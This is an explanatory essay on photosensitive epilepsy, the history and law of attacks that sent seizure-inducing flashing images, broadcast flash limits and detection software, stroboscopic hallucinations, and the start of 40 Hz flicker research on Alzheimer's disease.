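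Susceptibility rises through childhood. In one study, 1 per cent of children under five (53 of 5,055) had the response, compared with 4.6 per cent of those aged 10 to 15. Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité, Acharya and colleagues (2025) write in *Frequently asked questions and answers on Visually-Provoked (Photosensitive) epilepsy* that about half of people with the condition eventually outgrow it. The evidence for this is thin. In one study, 10 of 18 unmedicated patients had lost their photosensitivity by their mid-twenties, but in a later one at least two-thirds of patients kept it.

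Women and girls are about twice as likely as men and boys to have photosensitive epilepsy. In the Chinese study, 24 of the 31 children were girls. Sex hormones may play a part, since the risk seems highest for girls around the start of puberty, but no one has established how.

Genes strongly influence photosensitivity. If one identical twin is photosensitive, the other almost always is too, and brothers and sisters of a photosensitive person have about five times the usual risk. Children of photosensitive women have a 25 per cent chance of showing the response, but only half of those who show it develop epilepsy, so it seems that people can inherit the response without the seizures. Researchers have found several candidate genes but no single cause. One of them, *GABRA1*, encodes part of a receptor through which neurons inhibit one another. About half of patients with mutations in it have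 the response, which fits the idea that inhibition is failing.

A seizure can be the first sign of photosensitivity, as it was for most of the patients in Aichi. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* describes two nine-year-old girls who stopped responding and stared for several minutes after looking at the same type of toy pen. One had already had a seizure on a fairground ride with strobe lights. The other had no earlier seizures and had none in the next two years, while she took medication and avoided flashing lights. Her brain scan was normal and a test of 372 genes associated with epilepsy found nothing, so an ordinary medical examination would not have revealed the risk.

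### Could flicker cause a seizure in anyone?

Whether flicker can cause a seizure in someone who isn't photosensitive depends partly on definition, because doctors would describe almost anyone who had a seizure from flicker as photosensitive. A more useful question is whether flicker could cause a seizure in a person who has no abnormal response to standard test flashes.

There are some hints that flicker might set off seizures in people who are not photosensitive. In a study of 35 people who had had a seizure while playing a video game, only 52 per cent showed a photoparoxysmal response when tested. But tiredness, excitement or coincidence might explain some of the other seizures, and the standard test may have missed some photosensitive people. Fisher and colleagues warn that real life contains a far wider range of light triggers than any laboratory uses, and that symptoms can begin minutes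 after exposure.

Susceptibility also seems to be more a matter of degree than a trait that people either have or lack. The critical area of cortex varies between people, and antiseizure drugs can change how easily flashes affect the same person. Many patients report that lack of sleep helps bring on their seizures. The patterns most likely to cause seizures also give other people discomfort and illusions of colour, shape or movement. Perhaps a strong enough signal could cause a seizure in anyone.

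However, a healthy visual cortex seems to resist being driven harder. *Visual gamma oscillations predict sensory sensitivity in females* reports that the gamma response to moving stripes weakens once the stripes move fast enough to excite the cortex strongly. The researchers treat this weakening as a measure of gain control, the cortex's ability to limit its own response. People whose response weakens only slightly tend to be more sensitive to sights and sounds in general. In the flicker experiment by Duecker and colleagues, the response to flicker grew by as much as 400 per cent, but the brain's own gamma rhythm did not synchronise with it. If gain control works, a more intense signal may achieve little more than a moderate one.

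Routine EEG tests use fairly strong stimulation, flashing a bright lamp close to the face at many different rates. Yet even by the highest of the usual estimates, only about 8 per cent of people have an abnormal response. The flashes also make some healthy people's facial muscles twitch, which can look like epilepsy in the recording but is not a seizure.

Electrical stimulation of a small part of the visual cortex can start a seizure, at least in some people. *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing* reports on volunteers with experimental implants that stimulate the visual cortex to produce spots of light. When researchers activated 16 electrodes almost simultaneously in one volunteer, a seizure began three seconds later. The volunteer saw diffuse flashes and remained conscious. A second volunteer also had seizure activity, which the team recognised only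 when it reviewed the recording days later. A screen can't stimulate the cortex directly like this, because its signal has to pass through the retina and thalamus first.

None of this sets an upper limit on what flicker can do. Researchers can't ethically search for flicker that causes seizures in healthy people, and their tests use short bursts at fixed rates. Virtual reality headsets can fill much more of a person's view than a television can. The limited evidence suggests they pose no special danger unless the content flashes, but no one has used them to look for the strongest possible effect.

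Flicker on an ordinary screen seems unlikely to cause a seizure in most healthy viewers, since few people react even to a bright lamp. A signal designed to cause harm would be more likely to work in people who already have a photoparoxysmal response. By the usual estimates, more than nine in ten of them have never had a light-induced seizure.

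## Flashing images sent as attacks, and the limits on screens

Since at least 2008, people have posted flashing images online to give strangers seizures. They have targeted the small group most likely to have seizures from flicker, either by posting where people with epilepsy meet or by singling out someone whose epilepsy was publicly known.

### From a patients' forum to Twitter

In March 2008, attackers posted hundreds of flashing pictures and links to flashing pages on a support forum run by the Epilepsy Foundation, an American charity. HotHardware's *Hackers Assault Epilepsy Patients via Computer* reports migraines and seizures in some users, whereas Wilson's *Hackers Attack Epilepsy Site* mentions severe migraines and "near-seizure reactions". A director of the foundation knew of only a handful of victims but thought others might be avoiding the forum and therefore not reporting their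 symptoms. The foundation closed the forum briefly. According to HCPLive, it then barred members from posting animated images or direct links and had moderators on duty around the clock.

The best-documented attack targeted one person, the journalist Kurt Eichenwald, who had written publicly about his epilepsy. On 15 December 2016 he opened a Twitter message containing a strobing animation and the words "You deserve a seizure for your post." He immediately had a seizure, according to allegations in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Arrested for Cyberstalking*. Investigators traced the message to John Rivello, whose account had also sent messages such as "I know he has epilepsy" and "I hope this sends him into a seizure".

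The seizure lasted eight minutes. Chambers (2017) reports in *Cybercrime Roundup* that Eichenwald lost feeling in his left hand and had trouble speaking for several weeks. If so, the harm far outlasted the signal, though presumably because of the seizure and not the light itself. The sender could choose his victim, unlike the makers of the *Pokémon* episode, but he too could cause nothing but a seizure.

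American law had no offence that clearly fitted the attack. Federal prosecutors charged Rivello with cyberstalking in March 2017 and dropped the charge that November. His lawyer argued that the statute required a pattern of messages, as Curriden (2017) reports in *Feds Drop Charges Against Ex-Marine in Seizure-Inducing Tweet*. A Texas grand jury indicted him for assault with a deadly weapon, which it listed as a tweet, a GIF (a short looping animation), an electronic device and hands (Roberts, 2017). FOX 4's *Man expected to plead guilty for sending tweet that caused journalist's seizure* reports that he was due to plead guilty to aggravated assault about three years after the attack, but the hearing did not go ahead that day. The criminal case was still pending in September 2020.

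Eichenwald also sued. His lawyer told reporters that the message was "designed to have a physical effect" and not to persuade anyone, according to The Register's *Bloke cuffed after 'You deserve a seizure' GIF tweet* (2017). In *Eichenwald v. Rivello* (2018), a federal court in Maryland dismissed one claim but let the others proceed. The judge seems to have accepted the lawyer's argument, which is close to the distinction between direct effects and persuasion. Vogeler's *No, You Can't Cyberzap People* quotes the judge calling the GIF "a physical tool". No jury decided whether a flashing image can amount to battery, because Rivello offered to accept a judgment against him. He agreed to pay $100,000, according to *Maryland man who tweeted image to cause seizure will pay $100,000* (Mealey's, 2020).

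Later attackers again targeted groups. In November 2019 they posted more than 30 flashing tweets on the Epilepsy Foundation's Twitter feed, which had thousands of followers. The foundation filed a criminal complaint with federal and state prosecutors in Maryland. Threatpost reports that flashing lights or patterns can trigger seizures in about 3 per cent of people with epilepsy, roughly 120 times the usual estimate of 1 in 4,000 for the whole population. A charity's followers are therefore a far more vulnerable audience than television viewers, even if many are relatives or supporters who don't have epilepsy.

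In 2020 Zach, an eight-year-old British boy with epilepsy, was raising money for the Epilepsy Society when attackers flooded the charity's profile with flashing images. Zach came to no harm, but other people with epilepsy reported seizures after looking at posts about the fundraiser, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In response, Twitter blocked certain search terms in its GIF library.

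### A crime of sending flashing images

The attack on Zach's fundraiser led to a campaign for a specific criminal offence, known as Zach's law. The offence became section 183 of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* and has been in force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland since 31 January 2024. Woods and Antoniou explain in *The OSB and the Part 10 Comms Offences* that it was one of three communications offences left in the bill after a much broader one, based on harm in general, was dropped in November 2022 over concerns about free expression.

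A person commits the offence by sending a flashing image electronically, without a reasonable excuse, intending it to harm someone with epilepsy. One of two further conditions must hold. Either the sender believes that a particular person, whom they know or suspect to have epilepsy, might see the image, or it is reasonably foreseeable that someone with epilepsy will see it. The first condition would fit the attack on Eichenwald, and the second the campaigns against the charities.

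A sender who intends harm can be guilty even if nobody has a seizure, and the intended harm can be alarm or distress as well as a seizure. A single image is enough, which avoids the difficulty that Rivello's lawyer raised about the American statute. The offence covers links to flashing images and images that play only when the viewer presses a button. Causing an image to be sent also counts as sending it, which would presumably cover someone who used a program to post the image. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

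The section exempts healthcare professionals acting in that role and internet services that merely carry the message. It also doesn't apply to careless animators, because they don't intend harm. Technical limits on what screens show are meant to prevent another accident like the *Pokémon* broadcast.

### Four limits and how they combine

*International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy*, by Jordan and Vanderheiden, compares the five main sets of limits. These come from Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator; Japanese broadcasters; two international standards bodies, the ITU and ISO; and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), whose rules cover web pages. All five limit the same four features but differ in some details.

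| Feature | Usual limit |
|---|---|
| Flash rate | No more than 3 flashes in any one second |
| Brightness | Changes of less than 20 candelas per square metre, if the darker image is below 160 |
| Red | No changes to or from a saturated red |
| Area | No more than a quarter of the screen flashing at once |

A flash is a pair of opposite changes, such as dark to light and back, so three flashes make six changes. Most of the guidelines assume that a screen's brightest white measures 200 candelas per square metre, a unit of brightness, so 20 is a tenth of full brightness. Red has its own limit because a flash involving saturated red can be dangerous even when the brightness hardly changes. ISO and the W3C define a saturated red as one in which red makes up at least 80 per cent of the combined red, green and blue signal.

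A sequence fails only if it exceeds the limits on rate, area, and either brightness or red. It can therefore exceed up to three of these limits and still pass.

Suppose a clip switches the whole screen from white to black and back twice a second. The brightness changes by almost 200 candelas per square metre, about ten times the limit, but the clip passes four of the five sets of guidelines because it has only two flashes a second. It would fail in Japan, where a large change across at least 80 per cent of the screen counts as a change of scene and only three are allowed in a second, because it has four. The *Pokémon* explosion, by contrast, flashed at four times the permitted rate, over the whole screen and in deep red, though its brightness changed by only 25 candelas per square metre.

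A clip that meets the limits is not completely safe. When researchers tested 170 people with photosensitive epilepsy, about 3 per cent had abnormal EEG discharges at three flashes a second, compared with nearly 90 per cent at the rate that triggered them most often. The researchers used a lamp much brighter than a television, so the risk from a screen is probably lower.

### Where the estimate of 0.1 per cent comes from

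Binnie, Emmett and colleagues (2002), in *Characterizing the Flashing Television Images that Precipitate Seizures*, studied how much risk such limits leave, using clinical studies, statistics of ordinary broadcast images, and sequences that viewers had linked to seizures. Their work contributed to the British guidance of 2001. They estimated that only about 0.1 per cent of the people who would respond to the strongest possible flicker on a 60-inch television would remain at risk from images that kept to the 2001 limits.

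Jordan and Vanderheiden's model assumes that rate, brightness and area act independently, so lowering one reduces the number of people at risk by the same proportion whatever the others are. They estimate that, with each limit applied on its own, about 3 per cent of sensitive people would still respond at the permitted rate, 7 per cent at the permitted brightness change and 39 per cent at the permitted area. Multiplying the three shares gives 0.03 × 0.07 × 0.39, or about 0.08 per cent, which is close to the published figure.

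The assumption may well be wrong, because some people could be unusually sensitive to flicker of every kind. The few who respond to slow flashes would then also tend to respond to faint or small ones. At the extreme, the share left at risk could be as high as 3 per cent, some thirty times the estimate. The experiments behind the limits don't show whether sensitivities overlap in this way, because they generally varied one feature while keeping the others strong.

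The multiplication also suggests that the 0.1 per cent applies to images that stay within all the limits, but a clip passes if it meets any one of them. The black-and-white clip passes only because of its slow rate, so 2 or 3 per cent is a better guess for the share of sensitive people it would affect.

Some practical evidence suggests that the limits work. Complaints and cases fell in Britain and Japan, where the authorities enforce the limits. Ofcom's published decisions from 2005 to 2021 include only 30 broadcasts that broke the rules. The Epilepsy Society (2025) tells patients that British television programmes are generally unlikely to trigger a seizure.

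### Machines that look for flashes

Checking one minute of suspect footage by eye, frame by frame, could take a person 30 to 60 minutes. Since 2001 broadcasters have been able to use the Harding Flash and Pattern Analyzer, software that measures changes in brightness and colour and compares them with the guidelines, so they can correct a programme before it airs.

Social media companies have much more material to check, from millions of users. TikTok screens uploaded videos automatically and lets users skip the ones it flags. Other services depend more on users' reports and on moderators, who may act too late. Looking away is not a reliable defence, because people take at least 160 milliseconds to react, and a screen running at 60 frames a second shows about nine frames in that time.

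Software can also dim flashing images as they play. In 2022 the video-calling service Zoom added a function that does this when someone shares a screen. In 2023 Apple added a setting called Dim Flashing Lights to its phones, computers and televisions. Because the setting works on the device, it can in principle dim a flashing image no matter who sent it.

The best evidence for altering the picture comes from an older Japanese filter that smoothed rapid changes between frames. It eliminated abnormal EEG responses in all 11 photosensitive patients who tried it. Jordan and Vanderheiden noted in 2024 that nobody had formally tested Apple's method on photosensitive people. Settings like Apple's also help only people who know they need to turn them on.

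Newer displays weaken some of the limits. An image change that alters brightness by 20 candelas per square metre on a 200-candela screen alters it by 50 on a 500-candela screen, and many phones can go brighter still. This may matter less in practice, since people indoors usually choose settings below 200. Screen size is a more serious problem. The rule limiting flashes to a quarter of the screen dates from small televisions watched from across a room. On a 19-inch computer monitor at a normal distance, an estimated 57 per cent of sensitive people would still respond if a quarter of the screen flashed at the most provocative rate and brightness. The W3C's rule limits flashing to a quarter of any patch of the visual field 10 degrees across, which lowers the share to about 16 per cent. In a virtual reality headset, a quarter of the view is so large that the older rule gives essentially no protection.

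Games and virtual worlds create their pictures as the player moves, so nobody can check every sequence in advance. A player might produce flashes by looking quickly back and forth between a bright object and a dark one. *Photic- and pattern-induced seizures* pointed out in 2005 that limits are easier to apply to fixed media than to interactive ones. Software on the device would have to check each frame as it appears and change it within a fraction of a second. This seems feasible, because several research programs have analysed video in real time, but the filter also has to leave the game playable.

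All these tools depend on dangerous flicker having simple, measurable features. A program can measure the rate, brightness, redness and size of flashes without recognising objects on the screen or knowing anything about the viewer. That makes a known harmful signal fairly easy to filter, even if the sender has disguised it as a cartoon or a greeting. A harmful signal with unfamiliar features would get through until someone worked out what to measure. For example, the guidelines began to treat red flashes as a separate risk only after the *Pokémon* broadcast.

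## Hallucinations from stroboscopic light

Most people can look at bright flicker without having a seizure, but they are likely to see things that are not there. Within seconds, a plain white light flashing about ten times a second seems to fill with moving patterns, often in colour. Hewitt, Amaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stroboscopically induced visual hallucinations*, put the effective range at roughly 5 to 50 Hz. They call these experiences hallucinations even though viewers normally know the patterns are not real.

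### What people see

In the usual set-up, a person sits with closed eyes in front of a strobe lamp. The eyelids spread the light evenly across the field of view. People then report checkerboards, honeycombs, cobwebs, tunnels and spirals, which may rotate, pulse, rush towards them or merge. Many of these patterns match a small set of shapes that the psychologist Heinrich Klüver described in 1926 as recurring in visions caused by the drug mescaline. Others are less orderly, and some look more like the snow on an untuned television.

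Some people see objects and scenes. In the late 1950s, John Smythies sat 35 psychology students and staff at Cambridge in front of a strobe and asked them to describe and draw what they saw. In *A Number of Scenes in a Badly Cut Film*, Canales quotes one who saw "lovely tropical fish in a blue tank" and another who seemed to look down on London from a great height. Many saw wallpaper, mostly Victorian. A few saw a continual stream of trains, harbours, animals and people, but nobody saw letters of the alphabet.

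Such scenes are much rarer than patterns, and it is hard to tell how many of the reported scenes are really scenes. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a person who sees a checkerboard may call it a brick wall.

### From a candle flame to the Dreamachine

The Czech physiologist Jan Purkinje published the first known description of these hallucinations in 1819. He had faced a candle flame with his eyes closed and waved his hand in front of them. The Scottish scientist David Brewster later noticed a similar effect while walking beside a high iron railing, and found it so dazzling that he had to turn away.

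Researchers then paid the patterns little attention for about a century. In 1934, the Cambridge physiologists Adrian and Matthews flashed a car headlamp into their own eyes in an experiment to record brain waves. They found the coloured patterns a nuisance and tried to get rid of them.

After the war the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter used an electronic stroboscope as bright as 88,000 candles, partly to study epilepsy. His subjects reported mosaics and whirlpools, and occasionally whole scenes. Walter's work reached the writer William Burroughs and his circle. Ian Sommerville built a simple flicker device that ran on a record player, and the painter Brion Gysin promoted it as the Dreamachine. Gysin saw it as a means to spiritual enlightenment, according to *From stroboscope to dream machine* (ter Meulen, Tavy and Jacobs, 2009).

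Stroboscopic light has reached its largest audiences recently. Lumenate, a phone app launched in 2021 that flashes the phone's torch in time with music, has reached more than a million users. In 2022 a British art installation, also called Dreamachine, showed strobe light with music to tens of thousands of visitors. Some of the researchers who wrote the 2025 review helped create the installation.

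### Rate and rhythm

Allefeld and colleagues swept the flicker rate from 1 to 50 Hz and asked people what they saw. According to Rule, Stoffregen and Ermentrout (2011), in *A Model for the Origin and Properties of Flicker-Induced Geometric Phosphenes*, each person saw patterns over a fairly stable range of rates and tended to see the same forms each time. Someone controlling the light could therefore make better predictions for a person they had already tested than for a stranger.

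Drawings and descriptions are hard to compare, so Pearson, Chiou and colleagues (2016), in *Sensory dynamics of visual hallucinations in the normal population*, looked for a hallucination simple enough to measure. They flickered a thin white ring on a black screen, and every participant saw pale grey blobs appear in the ring and travel around it. The team then drew a second ring with real grey blobs inside the first, varied the contrast of the real blobs, and asked participants whether the real or the hallucinated blobs stood out more. In two experiments, with 28 and 24 people, the hallucination was strongest when the ring flickered at about 11 Hz.

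The team also tested whether the blobs came from the eye or the brain. Using mirrors, they showed 20 people a separate ring to each eye, flickering at 2.5 Hz. When the two rings flashed alternately, neurons that combine signals from both eyes received about 5 flashes a second, and the blobs became stronger, as expected if 5 Hz is closer to the best rate. At 21 Hz, alternating the rings made the blobs weaker. Each retina received the same flicker whether the rings flashed together or alternately, so the difference can't come from the retina alone.

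Amaya, Behrens and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of frequency and rhythmicity on flicker light-induced hallucinatory phenomena*, compared flicker rates using the more usual closed-eye method. Twenty people sat in front of a strobe lamp for two minutes at a time, at 3, 8, 10 or 18 Hz, and rated what they had seen. Geometric patterns and movement were most intense at 10 Hz, and all three faster rates produced much more of both than 3 Hz did.

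The same experiment tested whether the flashes have to be regular. In one version the gaps between flashes varied moderately, and in another the flashes came in pairs with very uneven gaps. Regular flicker produced the strongest geometric patterns and the most uneven flicker the weakest, with the largest difference at 10 Hz. Every version delivered 300 milliseconds of light per second, so this difference came from the timing of the light rather than the amount. Blobs and "TV snow" depended on neither rate nor rhythm, which suggests that they come from the retina.

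### Why stripes in the cortex look like rings and spirals

The geometry probably owes a good deal to how the primary visual cortex lays out the visual field. It gives far more room to the centre of gaze than to the edges, and the layout is roughly logarithmic. If a point lies at a distance *r* from the centre of gaze and at an angle *θ* around it, its place in the cortex is approximately

*x* = ln *r*, *y* = *θ*

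where *x* and *y* are positions along and across the sheet of cortex, in arbitrary units, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Four rings around the centre of gaze, with radii of 1, 2, 4 and 8 degrees, have *x* positions of 0, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08 at every angle. Because each radius is double the one before, the rings become four straight stripes with equal gaps of about 0.69. Conversely, if some disturbance activates four evenly spaced stripes of cortex, the person should see four rings that widen towards the edge of vision, like the walls of a tunnel.

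Stripes in other directions produce other shapes:

| Stripes of activity in the cortex | Relation between *r* and *θ* | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | *r* stays the same while *θ* changes | Rings or a tunnel |
| Horizontal | *θ* stays the same while *r* changes | Rays from the centre |
| Diagonal | *θ* changes steadily with ln *r* | A spiral |

For a diagonal stripe, suppose *y* rises by a quarter turn each time *x* rises by 0.69. The stripe passes through a point 1 degree to the right of the centre of gaze, then 2 degrees above the centre, 4 degrees to its left and 8 degrees below it. These points lie on a spiral whose radius doubles with every quarter turn.

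Stripes of activity can arise in the visual cortex when the eyes see no stripes. In 1979 Ermentrout and Cowan, working on drug hallucinations, proposed a model in which neurons excite their close neighbours and inhibit those further away. A small patch that is more active than the rest strengthens itself and suppresses activity in a zone around it. Another patch can grow beyond that zone, and activity across the cortex settles into evenly spaced stripes or spots. In 2001 Bressloff and colleagues extended the model to produce more kinds of pattern by including the fact that many neurons in the visual cortex respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle.

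Rule and colleagues added flicker to a simulated cortex that is stable when left alone. After a disturbance, its activity oscillates at about 13 Hz while the disturbance dies away. Flashes at certain rates keep driving these oscillations until a uniform response across the cortex becomes unstable and a pattern forms. At about 18 Hz, the pattern was usually stripes. The active stripes and the gaps between them swapped places with each flash, so a full cycle took two flashes, or 110 milliseconds. The researchers speculate that a person would see this as a pulsing target or a rocking pinwheel. At about 9 Hz, the simulation produced hexagons, which a person might see as a honeycomb.

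In this model, the sender can't choose between rings, rays and spirals by changing the flicker. The same 18 Hz flashes produced vertical, horizontal or diagonal stripes, depending on small random differences in initial activity.

The model only partly matches what people report. In one experiment, people saw honeycombs and rectangles at around 10 Hz and spirals and lines at 20 to 30 Hz, as the model predicts, but most patterns also appeared over a broad range of flicker rates. The model predicts two separate ranges of effective rates, whereas experiments generally find one. People also see grids that spread evenly across the view, which are hard to explain if every pattern must be organised around the centre of gaze.

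### Waves in the mouse cortex, and other explanations

*Spatiotemporal resonance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Gulbinaite, Nazari and colleagues, 2024) reports the first recording of the predicted waves in a living brain, made in awake mice. Some flicker rates produced standing waves, whose peaks and troughs rise and fall in place, as on a plucked string. The waves were confined to the visual cortex, and their shape suggested that activity spreading across it interacts with its edges.

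In the mice, faster flicker produced finer patterns. In Medical Xpress' *Hallucinations from flickering lights* (2024), the researchers say people report the same change, but add that they don't yet have a definitive answer. The experiment shows that flicker can create the right sort of brain activity, but it can't show that this activity causes hallucinations, because a mouse can't report whether it is having one.

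The result also counts against the details of Rule's model. Within each of its two effective ranges, the model predicts coarser patterns as the flicker speeds up. Smythies found the opposite in the 1950s, when doubling the flicker rate seemed to make the pattern twice as fine. In 2011 Rule and colleagues discounted his observation because nobody had replicated it, but the mouse recordings make it more credible. There is now better support for the general idea that uniform flicker can produce uneven activity in visual cortex than for the model's specific equations.

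Hewitt and colleagues discuss three other explanations. One is that flicker entrains the brain's own alpha rhythm, which would explain why rates near 10 Hz work best and why irregular flicker works poorly. But Amaya and colleagues did not record brain activity during irregular flicker, so their result can't show that entrainment was the cause. The simulated cortex in Rule's model also responds best to well-timed flashes, even though it has no continuous rhythm to entrain.

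Another explanation involves the thalamus, the relay between eye and cortex. In *Flicker light stimulation induces thalamocortical hyperconnectivity with LGN and higher-order thalamic nuclei*, Amaya, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) found that activity in the thalamus and cortex became more closely linked during flicker. According to the 2025 review, regular flicker strengthened the links between some parts of the thalamus and later visual areas more than irregular flicker did, and people with stronger links reported more intense experiences. The links between the first visual relay and the primary visual cortex did not show this difference, which is hard to explain if the primary visual cortex alone produces the hallucinations.

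The remaining explanation is based on the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. Rhythmic flashes might upset the balance between prediction and correction. This explanation is the hardest to test because nobody has yet worked it out in detail for flicker. The explanations could all be partly right, for instance if waves in the primary visual cortex produce the geometric patterns and connections with the thalamus affect how vividly a person sees them.

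### How close it comes to a drug

*Altered states phenomena induced by visual flicker light stimulation* (Bartossek, Kemmerer and Schmidt, 2021) measured the strength of the effect with a questionnaire that drug researchers also use. The 24 participants were exposed to 20 minutes of flicker at 3 Hz on one day and at 10 Hz on another. The 10 Hz flicker scored 63 out of 100 on the scale for simple images such as colours and patterns. In other studies, people who had taken 100 micrograms of LSD averaged 64, and a typical score for a substantial dose of psilocybin was 61.

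The resemblance is mostly limited to simple images. Flicker scored 21 for complex scenes, 7 for spiritual experience and 3 for anxiety. The flicker and drug scores also come from different people in different studies, and people may use such a scale differently when they know they have taken LSD. Flicker at 3 Hz produces few geometric patterns but still scored 48 for simple images, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

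People overestimated how long they had been sitting there by 43 per cent under 10 Hz flicker, compared with 20 per cent under constant light. Many found the flicker relaxing or became drowsy. In *Flicker light stimulation enhances the emotional response to music*, Montgomery, Amaya and Schmidt (2024) used a procedure modelled on an earlier LSD experiment and found that flicker could also strengthen the feelings music evokes.

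Flickering light has a vivid visual effect, but there is little evidence that it puts the brain as a whole into a drug-like state. Signal diversity, a measure of how varied and unpredictable an EEG recording is, falls during sleep and anaesthesia and rises above its normal waking level under psychedelic drugs. Schwartzman and colleagues found that strobe light raises it too. However, Hewitt and colleagues report similar changes at flicker rates that do not cause hallucinations, so the measure may simply reflect the brain's response to flashing light.

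### Is an ordinary screen enough?

Most of these experiments used lamps much brighter than household lighting. Hewitt and colleagues say that 1,000 to 5,000 lumens at the closed eyelids reliably produces hallucinations. A household bulb emits about 800 lumens and a phone torch about 50. They add that hallucinations sometimes occur outside this range. More of a phone's light reaches the eyes when the phone is held close to the face.

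Stroboscopic hallucinations need much less light when the eyes are open. In *Visual hallucinations induced by Ganzflicker and Ganzfeld differ in frequency, complexity*, Shenyan, Lisi and colleagues (2024) sat 30 people 70 centimetres from a 32-inch monitor in a dark room. The screen switched between black and red ten times a second for 15 minutes. Its peak brightness was 70 candelas per square metre, about a third of what most broadcasting guidelines assume for a white screen. That was enough to produce tunnels, spinning circles and moving lines, so neither closed eyes nor a special lamp is necessary.

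The same people also spent 25 minutes with halved ping-pong balls over their eyes, looking at an even, steady glow, which can also cause hallucinations if viewed for long enough. Simple hallucinations were nearly six times as frequent under flicker as under the steady glow. Hallucinations of recognisable things, such as dogs, eyes and galaxies, were about equally frequent in both. Flicker seems to produce the patterns, while the more meaningful images seem to depend mainly on the viewer. The team had told everyone beforehand that they might see animals, faces or scenes, which may have encouraged some of the reports of recognisable things.

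Flicker affects nearly all healthy young volunteers. All of Pearson's participants saw blobs, and 21 of the 24 people in Bartossek and colleagues' experiment mentioned shapes or patterns when they described the 10 Hz flicker in their own words. The proportion may be lower in other groups. *Flickering Stimuli Do Not Reliably Induce Visual Hallucinations in Parkinson's Disease* reports that a stroboscope and a flickering screen each caused hallucinations in only 4 of 16 patients. Age, illness or differences in equipment might explain the lower rate. People who can't form mental images also report fewer effects.

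Participants in these experiments had agreed to sit through the flicker, but the patterns don't require cooperation, as Brewster discovered beside his railing. *The Dynamics of Visual Experience, an EEG Study of Subjective Pattern Formation* reports that they take between several hundred milliseconds and several seconds to appear, so a viewer could see some before looking away. On Shenyan's monitor, a 30-second practice run was normally long enough for a simple hallucination. Scenes tended to come later, with a peak more than four minutes in, and few people would watch a flashing red screen for that long unless they had chosen to.

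A hostile sender would also struggle to get such a display past the safety limits on screens. Shenyan's monitor flashed red across its whole area at more than three times the permitted rate, with a large change in brightness, so flash-detecting software should catch it easily. Flicker within the limit of three flashes a second is below the range in which many people hallucinate. A thin ring like Pearson's might pass because it covers so little of the screen, but it produces only grey blobs.

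### What a sender could choose

The sender can partly control the general character of the hallucination. Regular flicker near 10 Hz makes geometric patterns likely, and faster flicker made the blobs in Pearson's ring travel faster. The flicker rate also affects colour somewhat. In the experiment by Amaya and colleagues, the odds that a person reported bright blue were 6.7 times as high at 18 Hz as at 3 Hz. Shevelev and colleagues found that people were more likely to see radial patterns when the flicker matched their own alpha rhythm exactly than when it was 1 Hz faster or slower.

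Choosing a particular image is much harder. When nine people tracked the blobs in Pearson's ring for ten minutes, the blobs moved clockwise about half the time and anticlockwise the rest. Adding a real image can reduce this uncertainty. Billock and Tsou placed a small, faint pattern at the centre of a flickering field, and it stabilised the hallucination as a target or a pinwheel. Nobody has shown that flicker alone can make a person see a chosen face or word.

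Meaningful images may depend more on a person's expectations than on the light. Amaya and colleagues found that people who are easily absorbed in experiences reported more complex scenes at 10 Hz, but not more of the simple patterns. In research on hypnosis, people under strobe light rarely reported complex experiences unless experimenters had primed them to. A sender could perhaps steer the content by telling viewers what to expect, but much of that effect would come from suggestion rather than directly from the flicker.

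The hallucinations stop soon after the light does. Some psychotherapists value this because they can end a difficult session at once, which they couldn't do with a drug. Bartossek and colleagues found that both good and bad moods were slightly weaker after the flicker, though resting in a reclining chair for 20 minutes might have had the same effect. They measured mood only immediately afterwards, so they couldn't have detected a change that lasted for days. There is little evidence of a lasting effect in healthy people, but few researchers have looked for one.

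### Seizures, migraine and screening

The volunteers in these experiments were screened, so they were not a cross-section of the public. Bartossek and colleagues interviewed everyone and excluded people with neurological or psychiatric disorders. They also recorded each person's EEG during short bursts of flicker at six rates from 1 to 40 Hz, and during two minutes of deliberate overbreathing, to look for signs of photosensitive epilepsy. Amaya and colleagues also excluded people with migraine, and accepted only those who had passed an EEG test or had already used strobe light for recreation.

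Even so, one of Bartossek's participants dropped out with migraine symptoms after the 10 Hz session and had to be replaced. Flicker can also be unpleasant for people who are anxious or unusually sensitive to light. The studies show that serious harm is uncommon after careful screening, but their samples are too small to measure a risk of one in several thousand.

Earlier researchers were less careful. Walter found that his stroboscope could set off seizures in people who had never had one. In 1954 Richard Blum tested healthy people, people with brain damage and people with schizophrenia. One patient entered a catatonia-like state that lasted three days, far longer than any effect in the modern experiments, but a single case in a psychiatric patient doesn't show that the light was the only cause.

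In 1959 the physician William Kroger and the inventor Sidney Schneider introduced the Brainwave Synchronizer, a commercial strobe meant to hypnotise patients and reduce pain during surgery. Its light caused seizures in several patients. Later research found that it relieved pain only when patients had been told to expect relief, so the benefit came from suggestion.

Apps and art installations reach far more people than laboratories do, and an app can't screen its users with an EEG. The usual estimate is that 1 in 4,000 people are prone to light-induced seizures, which would mean about 250 in a million users if they were typical of the population. Those who know about their condition can heed a warning, but the others, like most of the *Pokémon* patients in Aichi, may have no reason to think it applies to them. The 2025 review gives no figures for seizures or other adverse events among the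 app's users or the installation's visitors.

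## Light and sound at 40 Hz as a treatment for Alzheimer's disease

Stroboscopic hallucinations end soon after the light stops, but some researchers hope that faster flicker, at 40 Hz, can have a lasting benefit by slowing Alzheimer's disease. The idea comes from experiments on mice. In November 2026 a company announced the results of a trial in which more than 600 patients were asked to wear flashing glasses and pulsing headphones for an hour a day for a year. The trial is the largest controlled test of whether daily light and sound can produce a lasting, useful change in the brain.

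### The mouse experiments

Alzheimer's disease gradually destroys memory and thinking. In the brain, protein fragments called amyloid beta clump into plaques, a protein called tau forms tangles, and gamma activity is disturbed. In about 2014 Hunter Iaccarino, a doctoral student in Li-Huei Tsai's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed inducing gamma activity in mice to see how it affected their amyloid. As The Transmitter's *Putting a bright idea to the test* recounts, he used optogenetics, which genetically alters neurons so that light delivered inside the brain makes them fire. Driving neurons at 40 Hz in the hippocampus, a region essential to memory, lowered the animals' amyloid.

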